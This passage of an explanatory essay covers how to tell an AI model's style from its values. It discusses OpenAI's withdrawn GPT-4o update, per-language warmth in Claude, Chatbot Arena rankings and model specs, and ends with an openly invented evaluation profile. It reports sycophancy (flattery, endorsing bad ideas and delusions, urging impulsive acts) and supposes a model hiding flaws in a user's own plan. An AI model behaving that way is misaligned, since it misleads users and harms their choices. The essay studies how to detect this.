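Suppose GPT-4's reasons lead by 1.2 pairs on virtue in the original versions and trail by 0.6 pairs after the swap. The effect of the reasons is (1.2 − 0.6)/2, or 0.3 pairs, and the effect of the prose is (1.2 + 0.6)/2, or 0.9 pairs. Three quarters of GPT-4's original lead on virtue would come from its prose.

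It also helps to check whether a trivial change to the question changes the verdict. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral choices could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". The researcher Maier told PsyPost about a similar fault, a bias towards "yes" or "no" that people don't share, and warned that compelling advice isn't necessarily sound. An eloquent defence of a verdict deserves little weight if the model would have defended the opposite verdict equally well under a different label.

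### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and within days it withdrew the new version for being sycophantic. Many people remember the episode as one about an irritating tone, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several different faults. Sorting them shows how much of the problem lay outside style:

| What the model did | Tone or endorsement |
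|---|---|
| Flattered users | Tone if it was a habit of speech, endorsement if it praised a bad idea |
| Validated users' doubts | Mostly endorsement, since it treated the doubts as justified |
| Fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions | Either, since heated language and taking the user's side can both do this |
| Urged impulsive actions | Endorsement, since this is a recommendation |

According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that GPT-4o praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". By calling them "disingenuous", OpenAI criticized their honesty as well as their tone.

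The update had combined several changes, including a reward for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but several were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on tests explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI did not require a sycophancy test before release, so it relied on the favourable results.

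The testers had noticed a real change in how the model sounded, but they might have found the more serious fault if they had also asked what it was now endorsing. A style profile alone would have had the same gap, because it could have recorded more compliments and exclamation marks but not whether the model was complimenting good ideas or terrible ones.

A developer can check whether an update has changed a model's advice or only its manner by writing plans in pairs, one sound and one with a serious flaw, and having users present each as their own. For example, two users might both want to resign tonight, one with a signed offer from another employer and one with no savings after an argument with the boss. The developer scores the warmth of each reply separately from its recommendation. If the update makes both replies warmer but the model still advises the second user to wait, only its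 manner has changed. If the model now tells both users to go ahead, its advice has changed, even if its tone is the same as before.

Users can make the opposite mistake when a model becomes colder. Many disliked GPT-5's businesslike tone, but a brisk "Don't resign tonight" may protect the second user better than a sympathetic paragraph that wishes them luck.

### Politeness or a moral difference

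Anthropic's study of Claude's conversations found that Claude sounds warmer in Hindi and more rigorous in Russian. A reader could take this as a difference in manners or as a difference in values, especially since the study uses the word "values".

There is a good case for a model adjusting its bluntness to the language it is using. Languages have different conventions for praise and criticism, so a phrase that sounds like a rave review in one may be ordinary courtesy in another. A reader who knows the convention allows for it. On this view, a model that was equally blunt in every language would be ruder in some of them, so what it conveyed would be less consistent.

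*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) offers some evidence that a model can adjust its manner without changing its position. Pourdavood turned 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes, into requests for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks how to respond to a son who has just said he is gay. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each request once with no country mentioned and once for each of 12 countries, named in an opening line such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". A judge model placed the advice on the survey's scale and classified how Claude presented it, for example as a clear instruction or as a balanced discussion.

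Naming the country modestly changed Claude's presentation, but the effect on its positions was indistinguishable from zero for all 12 countries. A person who scored 40 of the replies agreed closely with the judge on both measures. All the requests were in English, though, so the study tests how Claude responds to a user's stated country, not to their language. One presentation category was also partly moral, because a model that tells one parent to support a gay son and tells another that it depends on the family's culture is varying more than its politeness.

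A model can hold the same position everywhere without being neutral. Claude's survey answers were closest to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and on most questions they were more extreme than the average answer in any country surveyed.

One reason to see a moral difference is that someone about to borrow money for a business is owed the same warning in any language. If the Hindi answer is so encouraging that the user misses the warning, the model has served that user worse, even if it was following a convention. Anthropic also notes that its earlier evaluations found differences between languages in what Claude knows and how it handles sensitive requests. Those differences are harder to explain as politeness.

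Anthropic doesn't know what causes the variation in warmth, or how much of it is desirable. Training for consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data, or the texts may include more professional writing in some languages than in others. In either case, the variation wouldn't be a convention that the model had sensibly adopted.

A developer can test the two readings by checking what users understand. Translators put the same flawed business plan into Hindi and Russian, the model reviews both versions, and native speakers read the reviews and say whether they would go ahead with the plan. If 90% of the Russian readers and 88% of the Hindi readers say no, the extra warmth in Hindi is probably just courtesy. If only 55% of the Hindi readers say no, the Hindi review didn't make the warning clear enough. The developer should also test reviews by competent human advisers in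 each language, in case Hindi readers are more willing to take risks.

### When most users prefer a style

A model that wins most of its votes on Chatbot Arena may have a style that many people like, but that doesn't make it the best choice for a particular user. If 60% of users prefer bullet points and 40% prefer paragraphs, a model that always uses bullet points will win 60% of the votes on format and still annoy the other 40% of users.

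In 2026, researchers ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared each ranking with the overall one. With the Bradley-Terry method, the average correlation was 0.04, and for 57% of users the correlation was close to zero or negative. With Elo scores, the average correlation was 0.43.

These results suggest that an overall ranking is a poor guide to what any one person will like. The figures of 0.04 and 0.43 come from the same users. One likely reason they differ is that even active users vote on only a few of the possible pairs of models. Elo changes a score only a little after each vote, while Bradley-Terry, unless the researcher constrains the method, can give an extreme score to a model that has won its only contest.

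Noise in the individual rankings also lowers both correlations. But some of the disagreement seems real, because the topics users asked about and their writing style helped predict their rankings. To find out how much, a researcher could split each user's votes in half and check whether the two halves agree with each other more than with the overall ranking.

A company can avoid most of this difficulty by asking its own users. It should also keep their votes separate from any judgement about values, since the users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o liked it too.

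### How OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

Developers' documents also divide a model's character into style and values, though not always as a profile does. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

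Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version of the Model Spec drops much of the detailed style guidance and keeps firm safety boundaries. An earlier version had a section called "Use appropriate style", which OpenAI described as default guidance on formatting and delivery. A user who notices that ChatGPT has started using more bullet points may therefore find no written rule against it. But the new version still covers some matters of manner under care, which includes following social and professional norms, so joking with someone who is planning a funeral could still fall short.

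The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to part of this sorting, arguing in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that loving humanity is not a style. Mowshowitz points out that "Love humanity" and "Be curious" used to be sections of their own, and that OpenAI cut them back as part of "deleting style guidance". The questions for sorting traits support the objection about loving humanity, since few people would accept the opposite trait in another model. Curiosity is harder to classify, because it can mean either asking a lot of questions or caring about the truth. Mowshowitz adds that some of both ideas remains in the document and that its red lines are unchanged.

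The Spec also ranks its rules by who may override them. Users can switch off a user-level principle but not a root-level one. This resembles Turiel's question about whether a head teacher's permission would make something acceptable, but a principle that users can switch off can still concern more than style. For example, "Love humanity" was a user-level section, and OpenAI has now moved its principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level.

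Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The difference affects how to read a profile, because Anthropic names warmth, alongside honesty and caution, as a core value in the constitution. If a new Claude model used fewer sympathetic phrases, a style profile would record a change of manner, but a reader of the constitution might think Claude had lost one of its values. They would need to know whether Claude had also become less attentive to what users need, which a count of sympathetic phrases can't show.

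### Reading an invented profile

Suppose a company runs an English-language chatbot for people starting small businesses. Its supplier offers an updated model, describes it as "warmer, more concise and preferred by users", and sends the profile behind the claim. All the figures are invented, and the last column gives a 95% interval for each change.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Change |
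|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth of wording when it agrees with the user (0–100) | 58 | 70 | +12 ± 4 |
| Warmth of wording when it disagrees (0–100) | 45 | 46 | +1 ± 5 |
| Words per answer | 210 | 160 | −50 ± 10 |
| Caveats per answer | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.9 ± 0.2 |
| Sound plans it recommends, out of 300 | 84% | 88% | +4 ± 6 points |
| Flawed plans it recommends, out of 300 | 12% | 27% | +15 ± 6 points |
| Pairs of opposite moral claims where it agrees with both, out of 300 | 6% | 8% | +2 ± 4 points |

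In 1,000 blind votes by the supplier's other customers, the new version won 61%.

The company can conclude that the new version writes shorter answers with fewer caveats and uses warmer wording when it agrees with a user. Calling the new version "warmer" would be too broad, because there is no clear change when it disagrees. If it tells a user that their plan is bad, it will probably do so in much the same tone as before.

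The new version also recommends more than twice as many flawed plans, while its recommendations of sound plans barely changed, so the increase isn't just general enthusiasm. The difference between the two rates fell from 72 points to 61, which means the model has become worse at telling good plans from bad ones, or at least at acting on the difference. The supplier's description omitted this, though it matters more to this company than anything else in the table.

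The profile doesn't show that the new version cares more about its users, or that it has become dishonest. The supplier may have changed several things at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so the profile also doesn't show that the warmth caused the bad recommendations. The results on the moral claims don't clearly show that the model has become more likely to agree with everyone, although an increase of up to six points would fit the data. The 61% of votes came from other companies' customers, who may have liked the encouragement.

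The drop in caveats is the hardest result to interpret because every caveat counts the same, however useful it is. The new version may have stopped adding "results may vary" to every answer, which few people would miss, or it may have stopped mentioning that a plan needs a licence the user doesn't have.

The next test should therefore use the 300 flawed plans again. The company gives each plan to both versions twice, once as the user's own idea and once as an anonymous plan with a request to list its problems. A person or a judge model then checks whether each answer mentions the flaw. The result would point to one of these explanations:

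- If the new version misses the flaw even in the anonymous plans, while the old version finds it, the update has probably made the model worse at analysing plans. This is a loss of ability, not a change in its values.
- If it finds the flaw in an anonymous plan but leaves it out when the plan is the user's own, it is withholding bad news. The company should treat that as a problem of honesty, however kind the answer sounds.
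- If it mentions the flaw both times and still recommends the user's plan, it may be giving more weight to the user's freedom to take risks. Some people would defend that as respect, so the company has to decide whether it wants such an adviser.

The answer may differ from plan to plan, so someone should also read the replies. The new version recommended 81 of the flawed plans and the old version recommended 36, so someone could read all of those replies in a day.
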